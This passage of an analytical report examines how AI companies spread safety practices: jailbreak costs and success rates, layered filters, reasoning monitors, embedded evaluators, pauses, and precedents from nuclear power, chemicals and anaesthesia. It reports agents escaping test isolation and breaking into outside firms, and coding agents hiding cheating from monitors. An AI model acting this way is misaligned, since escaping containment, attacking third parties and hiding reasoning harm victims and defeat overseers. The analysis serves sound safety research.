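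| D's share of use | A's share of use | Harmful failures per million tasks | Fall in total if D halves its failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 13 | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 17 | 18% |
| 25% | 25% | 24.5 | 31% |

D contributes little to ordinary harm at a 2 percent share, however badly it performs, but causes most of it at 25 percent. A regulator who knew all four failure rates exactly would also need to know D's share to judge whether it deserved any attention.

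Deliberate misuse depends instead on where attackers go, which may be quite different from where ordinary customers go.

### How much time a safeguard buys

A company with a closed model can keep an ability behind its safeguards only until people can get it elsewhere. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the institute's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare" and notes that the gap was larger on some work than on the institute's narrow cyber tasks.

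Suppose criminals would misuse a new hacking ability at a steady rate for three years, until defenders had fixed the flaws it exploits. If every company with closed models had perfect safeguards and an equally capable open-weight model appeared after five months, the safeguards would prevent 14 percent of the misuse. If it appeared after ten months, they would prevent 28 percent. These shares depend heavily on how quickly defenders fix the flaws. If defenders needed only one year, a five-month delay would prevent 42 percent of the misuse.

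The same delay applies to each new ability, so safeguards at closed companies can keep limiting misuse of the newest and most dangerous abilities even though the companies lose control of older ones. But a poorly guarded closed model with the same ability would end the delay, because attackers who could break it for $58 would have no reason to wait five months for an open-weight model.

Safeguards on open-weight models have performed poorly in recent tests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but 98 to 100 percent of attacks succeeded. The easiest attack took about 15 minutes of work and had already circulated for use against an earlier DeepSeek model. The researchers ran the tests through DeepSeek's own service, which the company could still fix, unlike the copies people have already downloaded.

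A weakly guarded model can help an attacker only as far as its abilities allow. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. But it failed all 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to take control, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what a member of the public could get from each one.

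Open weights also help defenders. CBS News reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Claude models misclassified the work as an attack. In a July letter, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. An estimate that counted only the misuse of open-weight models would overstate the harm they add.

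### Whether the weakest model decides

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues, in line with the weakest-link rule, that the whole industry's security depends greatly on the weakest leading model that attackers can reach. Some evidence suggests that attackers do try different models. A study cited by The Decoder found that terrorist groups already use every major chatbot and jailbreak them when necessary.

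Attackers differ in skill, money and patience. FAR.AI describes a race in which an attacker keeps looking for a weak model but may give up or attract attention before finding one. A company with a closed model can suspend a suspicious account, and running a very large open-weight model privately takes expensive hardware. The expert's choices raised the share of attacks that became universal jailbreaks from 6 to 77 percent on Grok and from 2 to 46 percent on Gemini, but produced none on Claude or GPT. An expert who adapted each attack to the model's answers might do better.

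The number of successful attacks depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose it costs $15,000 to break A's or B's system, $278 to break C's and $58 to break D's, and that all four systems are equally useful to an attacker. Of 100 attackers, 60 have $100 each and try only the system they already use, 30 have $300 each and will try any system, and 10 can afford $15,000 each. If the 60 are spread across the companies in proportion to use, 6 of them use D and succeed. The other 40 attackers also succeed, for a total of 46.

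If D brought its safeguards up to A's level, its 6 casual attackers would fail, but the 30 with $300 would switch to C, so 40 attackers would still succeed. If C then improved too, those 30 would also fail, and only the 10 richest attackers would succeed. If C improved and D didn't, nothing would change, so C has little reason to go first.

An equally capable open-weight model would undo most of this benefit. If the 30 attackers with $300 could afford to run it, improvements at both C and D would stop only the 6 casual attackers at D.

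## What has spread between AI companies

C and D could adopt safeguards that A and B already use, but that takes time. For a few real techniques, the dates of first use and later adoption are public. In those cases, one close rival adopted the technique within months, while others took more than a year.

### How long adoption takes

Training on human feedback has the longest history. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to do what that model scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for developers in January 2022. Anthropic published its own version that April, DeepMind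 presented a research chatbot called Sparrow in September, and Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in July 2023. The method took four and a half years to get from a paper to a widely used product, and another 18 months to reach Meta, the last of the four companies.

Filters against misuse spread faster at first. Anthropic published its first classifiers in January 2025 and introduced layered defences in May, and OpenAI introduced its own in July. But FAR.AI could still break Google's and xAI's models cheaply in July 2026, so those two companies had either not adopted such defences or not made them work as well.

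OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic. It put a monitor for biological and chemical requests on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic's launch. Both companies feared that their newest models might help novices build weapons, so they could have arrived at similar safeguards independently. The dates alone aren't enough to tell whether that happened or one copied the other.

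It is harder to say when companies began monitoring models' written reasoning. Many models write out their working before they answer, and a second model can read that text for signs of cheating. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* reported that such monitoring caught coding agents planning to cheat on tests. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to keep reasoning readable.

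The idea therefore spread between companies in about four months, but companies use it mostly internally, and few dates of its use are public. The technique also requires a company to avoid training its models to make their reasoning look harmless, and rivals can't tell from a finished product whether it has done so. Outside checks are only beginning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month project inside OpenAI that will examine, among other things, whether a monitor could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its own oversight.

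The table gives the lags that can be dated. It includes published safety frameworks, which are commitments rather than techniques, because they followed a similar pattern.

| What spread | First company | Second company | Later companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for language models | OpenAI, January 2022 | Anthropic, after 3 months | DeepMind, 8 months; Meta, 18 months |
| Layered defences against misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, after 2 months | Google and xAI, still weaker after 14 months |
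| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, after 3 months | Google DeepMind, 8 months; Meta, 17 months |

The second company took less than the six months that B took in the earlier adoption example. But these lags probably make diffusion look faster than it is, because a technique that never spread has no second date and can't appear in such a table. The dates also record when a company first had any version of a technique, so a weak filter counts as much as a good one.

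Human feedback made chatbots much better products, an advantage most safety techniques lack. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work often makes a system more useful as well as safer, and that companies already have strong reasons to pursue usefulness. A misuse filter uses computing power and turns away some legitimate customers. That could explain why filters stopped spreading after the second company, but three histories are too few to separate the effect of these drawbacks from other causes, such as a company's size or its management's priorities.

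Adopting a safety technique can also increase harm across the industry. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose customers have avoided D's agents because the agents fail so often. D adopts a technique that halves their failure rate from 60 to 30 per million tasks, and their use triples. If all the new use adds to the industry's total, the industry has 20 harmful failures for every 17 it had before. Even if all the new use comes from A's customers, so that the total doesn't grow, the industry has 18 for every 17.

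### Papers, staff and shared tests

Publication helped spread all three techniques, but a paper leaves out much of what a company needs to make a method work. Staff who change companies bring some of that missing knowledge with them. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, another co-author, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and in 2024 to Anthropic. Anthropic's three-month lag in 2022 is less surprising given that some of its founders had worked at OpenAI while the method was new, and it is a poor guide to how fast a technique would reach a company that has hired nobody from the leaders.

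Companies also have a formal channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any of them led to a product change. The list doesn't include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. In the four-company example, this would be like A, B and C meeting regularly without D, which accounts for over a third of the ordinary harm.

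A more open exchange took place in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Such tests can expose blind spots that a company's own staff share. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models made few errors but were often unhelpful, declining to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A company that counted only errors would have missed this tradeoff. The two rivals were able to test each other's models without giving up their secrets, but neither measured how much safer the other's models became as a result.

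Felstead lists other ways companies could work together, including sharing reports of incidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety research, building test models jointly, setting technical standards, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Rivals have tried testing and information sharing in some form. A pause agreement would be closest to the common rule in Gan's model, but no group of leading companies appears to have made one.

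### Secrecy and competition law

Secrecy is the first of two obstacles that keep companies from sharing more, and they have both respectable and selfish reasons for it. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. When a finding could speed up capabilities, Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers consider sharing it only with groups working to reduce risk, perhaps through government safety institutes. This would slow the race but leave some companies without the finding.

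Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they can't share all of it. The evaluation group METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But the published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so rivals and regulators can't check all the reasoning.

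Competition law is the second obstacle, and it affects some kinds of cooperation far more than others. US law prohibits many agreements between competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a promise among AI companies to slow down as one of these agreements, and that existing legal protection for joint research covers it only partly. Exchanging technical warnings is much safer. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a comparison with a 2014 statement in which the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Warnings about jailbreaks or model flaws resemble that kind of sharing, but talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress do not.

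Companies disagree about how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three didn't need a waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies. Lehane's account suggests that it doesn't deter the largest ones from talking, but doesn't show what they felt able to discuss.

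US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. The acting head of the Justice Department's competition division offered to meet any company with a specific concern, and the department has reportedly considered new guidance.

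Guidance would help companies by telling them what the agencies intend to enforce, but it wouldn't bind private parties, who can bring their own cases. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new private lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress.

Sharing techniques therefore carries the least legal risk, and agreeing on speed carries the most. If Gan's model is roughly right, this is unfortunate, because a common rule reduces risk far more than one company's restraint. A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, since companies then wouldn't need to agree with each other.

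### Safety frameworks

Commitments are easier to copy than techniques because a company can adopt a commitment by publishing a document. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

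The frameworks share a basic structure. Each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. It promises stronger safeguards and better protection against theft if a model reaches a threshold for one of these abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also found that many of the frameworks include conditions for halting development or deployment. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so 12 frameworks with the same structure can allow very different levels of risk.

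Safety frameworks spread partly because companies had agreed a deadline with governments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. The timing of Meta's framework, 17 months after Anthropic's, therefore reflects the deadline at least as much as Anthropic's example. This is encouraging for anyone who wants slower companies to adopt a practice, because the deadline brought in several that had watched the leaders for over a year without following.

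Companies can also weaken their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

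Both changes make one company's precautions depend on what its rivals do. If A will hold back only while B does, and B only while D does, a single decision by D could release all three from their promises. This is close to the weakest-link rule, but applied to promises, and it could operate even for harms that otherwise add up. Anthropic's change came ten months after OpenAI's, but the order doesn't show that one caused the other, since both companies faced the same competition.

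Law may make some of these promises harder to withdraw. Most risk management is still voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, seven months after Anthropic weakened its earlier pledge, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company. Within hours, Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's largest rival, OpenAI, pledged the same for his company.

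Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR has the highest level, which gives it access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified.

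OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, looking for models that try to undermine oversight. Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will do two assessments of alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the fourth group, Goodfire, will analyse models during training mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

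The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If someone outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

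A company can thus copy another's promise in a day but take much longer to carry it out. A count of companies with embedded evaluators would have recorded full adoption by the second company after one month. It would not have captured the difference in what the evaluators can see, which matters most for whether they find anything.

Relations between evaluators and employees are also delicate. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The two had led the joint 2025 paper on readable reasoning while working elsewhere. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so,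 the programme could lose some of the informal warnings that make an evaluator inside a company more useful than one outside it.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could itself spread safety practices between them. Its staff may learn which monitoring methods work at one company and notice that the other lacks one. Confidentiality rules would stop them from passing on details, but they could ask better questions, and their published reports could set an expectation that both companies try to meet.

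The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document from 29 September 2026, extended part of this to more companies. The participants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the company behind Grok. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers: controls that track a model's behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes problems. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't limit speed.

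After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies in the Accord would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have held the first board review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it possible to check which companies follow through, but they don't guarantee comparable audits. One company could hire an auditor and give it METR's level of access, while another could limit its auditor to a few weeks of interviews.

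OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its evaluators, so the two commitments may already have affected each other. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise, which suggests to him that the Accord's weaker standard may be replacing it. If other companies do the same, a common minimum could lower standards at the most careful companies while raising them at the least careful. This resembles the weak standards in the market models, except that the companies would be responding to each other's promises rather than to a supplier's safety level.

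### What rivals did during the pauses

Race models differ on whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company holds back. Two companies held back in August 2026. OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

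Some rivals kept releasing models. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* reported a new model on 12 August, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model* reported another on 21 August. OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, and within days Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch* reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

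These releases are weak evidence that rivals took advantage of the pauses. A company that launches a model on 12 August must have decided to build it long before, and would probably have launched it anyway. A better measure would be how much computing power rivals moved into research during those weeks, but outsiders can't see that.

The August pauses also risked little. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, so a rival had little time to get ahead. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't react to slight restraint. The events of August fit that prediction, but they also fit the possibility that rivals would have raced hard if a pause had lasted six months.

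The timing also makes it hard to tell whether one company's restraint influenced another's. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back after discovering that their own agents had broken into other organisations, which gave each enough reason to stop regardless of what the other did. A clearer test would be a long pause at one company for a reason that didn't affect the others, but none happened in 2026.

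Anthropic dropped its formal pledge to pause in February, yet it paused some work in August. A company's written commitments therefore don't reliably predict its behaviour, and counting frameworks could underestimate restraint as well as overestimate it.

### Failures at several companies

The incidents behind the pauses happened during tests of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Holland & Knight report that about 95 percent of the agents ran the same unreleased model. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

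Anthropic announced its cases after OpenAI did, but they dated back as far as April, so the order of the announcements is not evidence that the problem spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. Attention to the problem did spread in July. ITPro describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face attack, presumably because other companies had a new reason to search old records and less to lose by reporting what they found. Public incidents can therefore cluster even if the failures occurred at a steady rate, and estimates of how often companies fail together will be too high if they rely on disclosure dates.

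Even so, a common cause is likely. The same contractor ran some of the tests in which models entered outside firms, so one network setup mistake could affect more than one company's models. Companies also train agents in similar ways, rewarding them for completing difficult tasks. When the task is to break into a simulated target, as in a test of hacking ability, an agent that can't tell it from a real one may attack both.

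These explanations call for different remedies. If the test environments were at fault, the contractor could fix them once and every client would benefit immediately. If the training was at fault, each company would have to change its own models, and the lags in the table above would apply. Faulty test environments would produce break-ins mainly in those tests, while faulty training would also produce them in ordinary work. Reports of OpenAI agents probing US government sites over the same summer are therefore some evidence that training was at fault, unless the probing also happened in a badly isolated test.

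Independent auditors at A and B wouldn't necessarily have caught a fault in a supplier the companies shared, because each auditor would have seen only one company's test results. Only someone who examined the contractor, or who worked at both companies, could have noticed that the same weakness threatened both.

A single incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show how it happened, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often such failures occur. If an industry has one such event in a year, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from one event in 40 years to more than five a year. Larger counts help only if someone also counts the opportunities for failure. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general cites 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control. Without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, nobody can say whether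 that is a high rate, or whether OpenAI is more dangerous than a company that keeps poorer records.

The Hugging Face attack also shows a gap in the sum for ordinary harm, which assumes that harm comes from customers' tasks. The agents in that attack were taking a test, no customer was involved, and the victim was another firm. A company with few customers could run as many agents in training and testing as the market leader does, and filters on its public products wouldn't cover any of them. For this kind of harm, $N$ should include the tasks agents perform inside the company, and D's 10 percent share of use is a poor guide to that number.

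## The record of other industries

Writers on AI often cite nuclear power, chemicals, anaesthesia and carmaking as precedents for cooperation on safety. These industries have decades of records on harm, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 cover a few months. Harm fell in each industry by at least one measure, but it is much harder to tell how much cooperation contributed.

### Nuclear power

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident happened at one company's plant, but the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. According to Trout, US nuclear operators realised they were "hostages of each other" and would have to police each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and an associated insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer is a mutual, meaning its customers own it, so an accident at one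 operator's plant costs the others money.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, grades them and recommends changes. The industry's mutual insurer uses the inspections to set premiums and insures only INPO members. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure but can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

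INPO reports in NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the industrial accident rate and workers' collective radiation dose have both fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels. Most plants now go a year without an automatic emergency shutdown.

Meltdowns are too rare to track this way. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000, and a later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. US reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate there would have been at least ten, so the danger has almost certainly fallen. But even this record is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,300, so the industry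 also counts events that could lead to an accident. Idaho National Laboratory tracks sixteen groups of these events, and found that plants lost their outside power supply less and less often between 2013 and 2022.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because every US operator belongs to it and there is no comparison group. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, credits INPO along with the operators' safety culture and a strong regulator that focuses on the largest risks. Trout notes that operators already had liability cover from a conventional insurer before Three Mile Island, and suggests that mutuals are better at this kind of policing. One accident is weak evidence for that, and Trout works for a company that insures AI agents.

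Shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other operators pressed them to settle, and they did.

### Chemicals

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

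The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

Many chemical companies never joined, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that they sampled 1,500 companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Members had reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than non-members. A later analysis of individual plants also found no benefit. In several versions of that analysis, joining raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by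 7 to 9 percent relative to non-members. The average plant cut its pollution by 6 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than a year's progress.

King and Lenox explain that such a programme could fail because membership makes companies look alike to outsiders, so a heavy polluter can join for the reputation and skip the expensive work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies free riding as a further problem, since a company benefits from the industry's better image whether or not it helped to improve it.

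Slower progress among members doesn't prove that the programme slowed them down, because companies with plants that were hard to clean up may have been keener to join. The comparison would also miss any benefit to non-members. If they copied the published practices, for instance, the programme could have lowered the industry's total pollution without members improving faster than the rest.

The association later added outside verification and a system for disciplining members. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that these changes seem to have helped, and that participants became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. AI companies' safety frameworks look more like the original programme, since each company judges itself.

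### Anaesthesia

Malpractice premiums for US anaesthetists rose in the 1970s. In the mid-1980s their professional society began collecting insurers' confidential files on claims that had been settled or dropped, and looking for mistakes that recurred across hospitals. In one analysis, *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers judged that monitoring both oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath could have prevented 93 percent of the preventable accidents. The society turned findings like this into recommended practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid premiums 15 to 25 percent lower, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

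The same report says that deaths fell tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other estimates differ widely:

- *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a twentyfold fall, to 1 in 200,000, but adds that the review it comes from gave no evidence of statistical significance.
- *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* finds that most recent studies show only a two- to threefold improvement on the 1980s.
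- *The Perioperative Surgical Home* puts the US rate at 1 in 1,000 in 1940 and about 1 in 15,000 in recent years, although patients are now older and sicker.

If the rate fell from 1 in 1,000 in 1940 to 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s, that tenfold drop came before anyone pooled the claims.

Experiments haven't settled whether oxygen monitors reduce deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which the monitors reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33 to 67 percent but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths. At a death rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial would need nearly a million patients to reliably detect a halving.

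Death and permanent brain damage made up 56 percent of claims in the 1970s and 32 percent in the 1990s, but the monitors may not have caused the drop. An analysis of 6,894 claims found a downward trend from 1975 to 2000 that didn't seem to change after the monitors came into use in 1986. Claims are also a poor sample of injuries, because many injured patients never file one.

Anaesthetists had other reasons to improve at the time. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* mentions a 1982 television documentary on anaesthesia deaths and a set of safety guidelines from Harvard's hospitals. Pooled claims probably helped, since they revealed patterns no single hospital could see, but the tenfold fall can't be attributed to them alone.

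### Road traffic

Federal data on US traffic track deaths per mile separately from the number of miles driven. The death rate fell 27 percent, from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.26 in 2023. Over the same period, the distance driven rose 38 percent, from about 2.36 to 3.25 trillion miles a year. As a result, annual deaths barely changed, from about 40,700 in 1994 to 40,900 in 2023. If the death rate had stayed at its 1994 level, about 56,000 people would have died in 2023.

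Insurers deserve some of the credit for safer cars. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27 percent lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and attributes much of the improvement to the ratings. The national death rate can't show how much the ratings achieved, because it also depends on seat-belt use, drink-driving laws, road quality and the speed of emergency care.

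The comparison also depends on the years chosen. In 2011 there were about 32,500 deaths, a fifth fewer than in 1994, although people drove about 25 percent more. The death rate was then 1.10 per 100 million miles and has since risen, so growth in driving explains only part of the total's return to its 1994 level. Most of that growth came from a larger population, not from people driving more because cars were safer.

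AI use is growing much faster than traffic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If use grew at that pace, the growth would cancel a 27 percent safety gain in about three months.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like the nuclear power industry, the AI industry has a few large companies that share a reputation. Three model providers account for more than 80 percent of business deployments, and Trout expects that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage all the leading developers. Each therefore has some reason to care about the others' safety.

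But AI has no agreed measure of harm to compare with deaths per mile or emergency shutdowns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that AI agents often fail silently, appearing to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. Each company also keeps its own incident records. US law allows insurers to pool what they learn from claims, but the history of cyber insurance suggests they may be slow to do so. Cyber insurers guarded their data as a competitive advantage, and major ones set up a shared body only in 2021. Some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

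AI products also change much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about 8 months for AI agents, 10 years for cars and 50 years for nuclear plants, and presents the short cycle as an advantage. The short cycle probably does help with common failures, which companies can notice and fix in the next version, but it is a disadvantage for rare ones. Reactors built up their 4,000 reactor-years with designs that changed little, while an AI model may be out of use before anyone has seen its worst failure.

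Competition may be the biggest difference. A US nuclear operator needs a licence, which gives INPO's warnings force. In the 1980s most operators were also regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing a safety method. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a foreign developer or one that publishes its models could stay outside a US mutual. If A, B and C in the four-company example formed a mutual without D, it would cover companies with yearly catastrophe risks of 1, 1 and 2 percent and leave out the one with 6 percent.

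### Shared residual liability

A law could require D to join. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when an AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading companies should have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. Friedman bases the proposal on the state guaranty associations through which US insurers pay a bankrupt competitor's claims.

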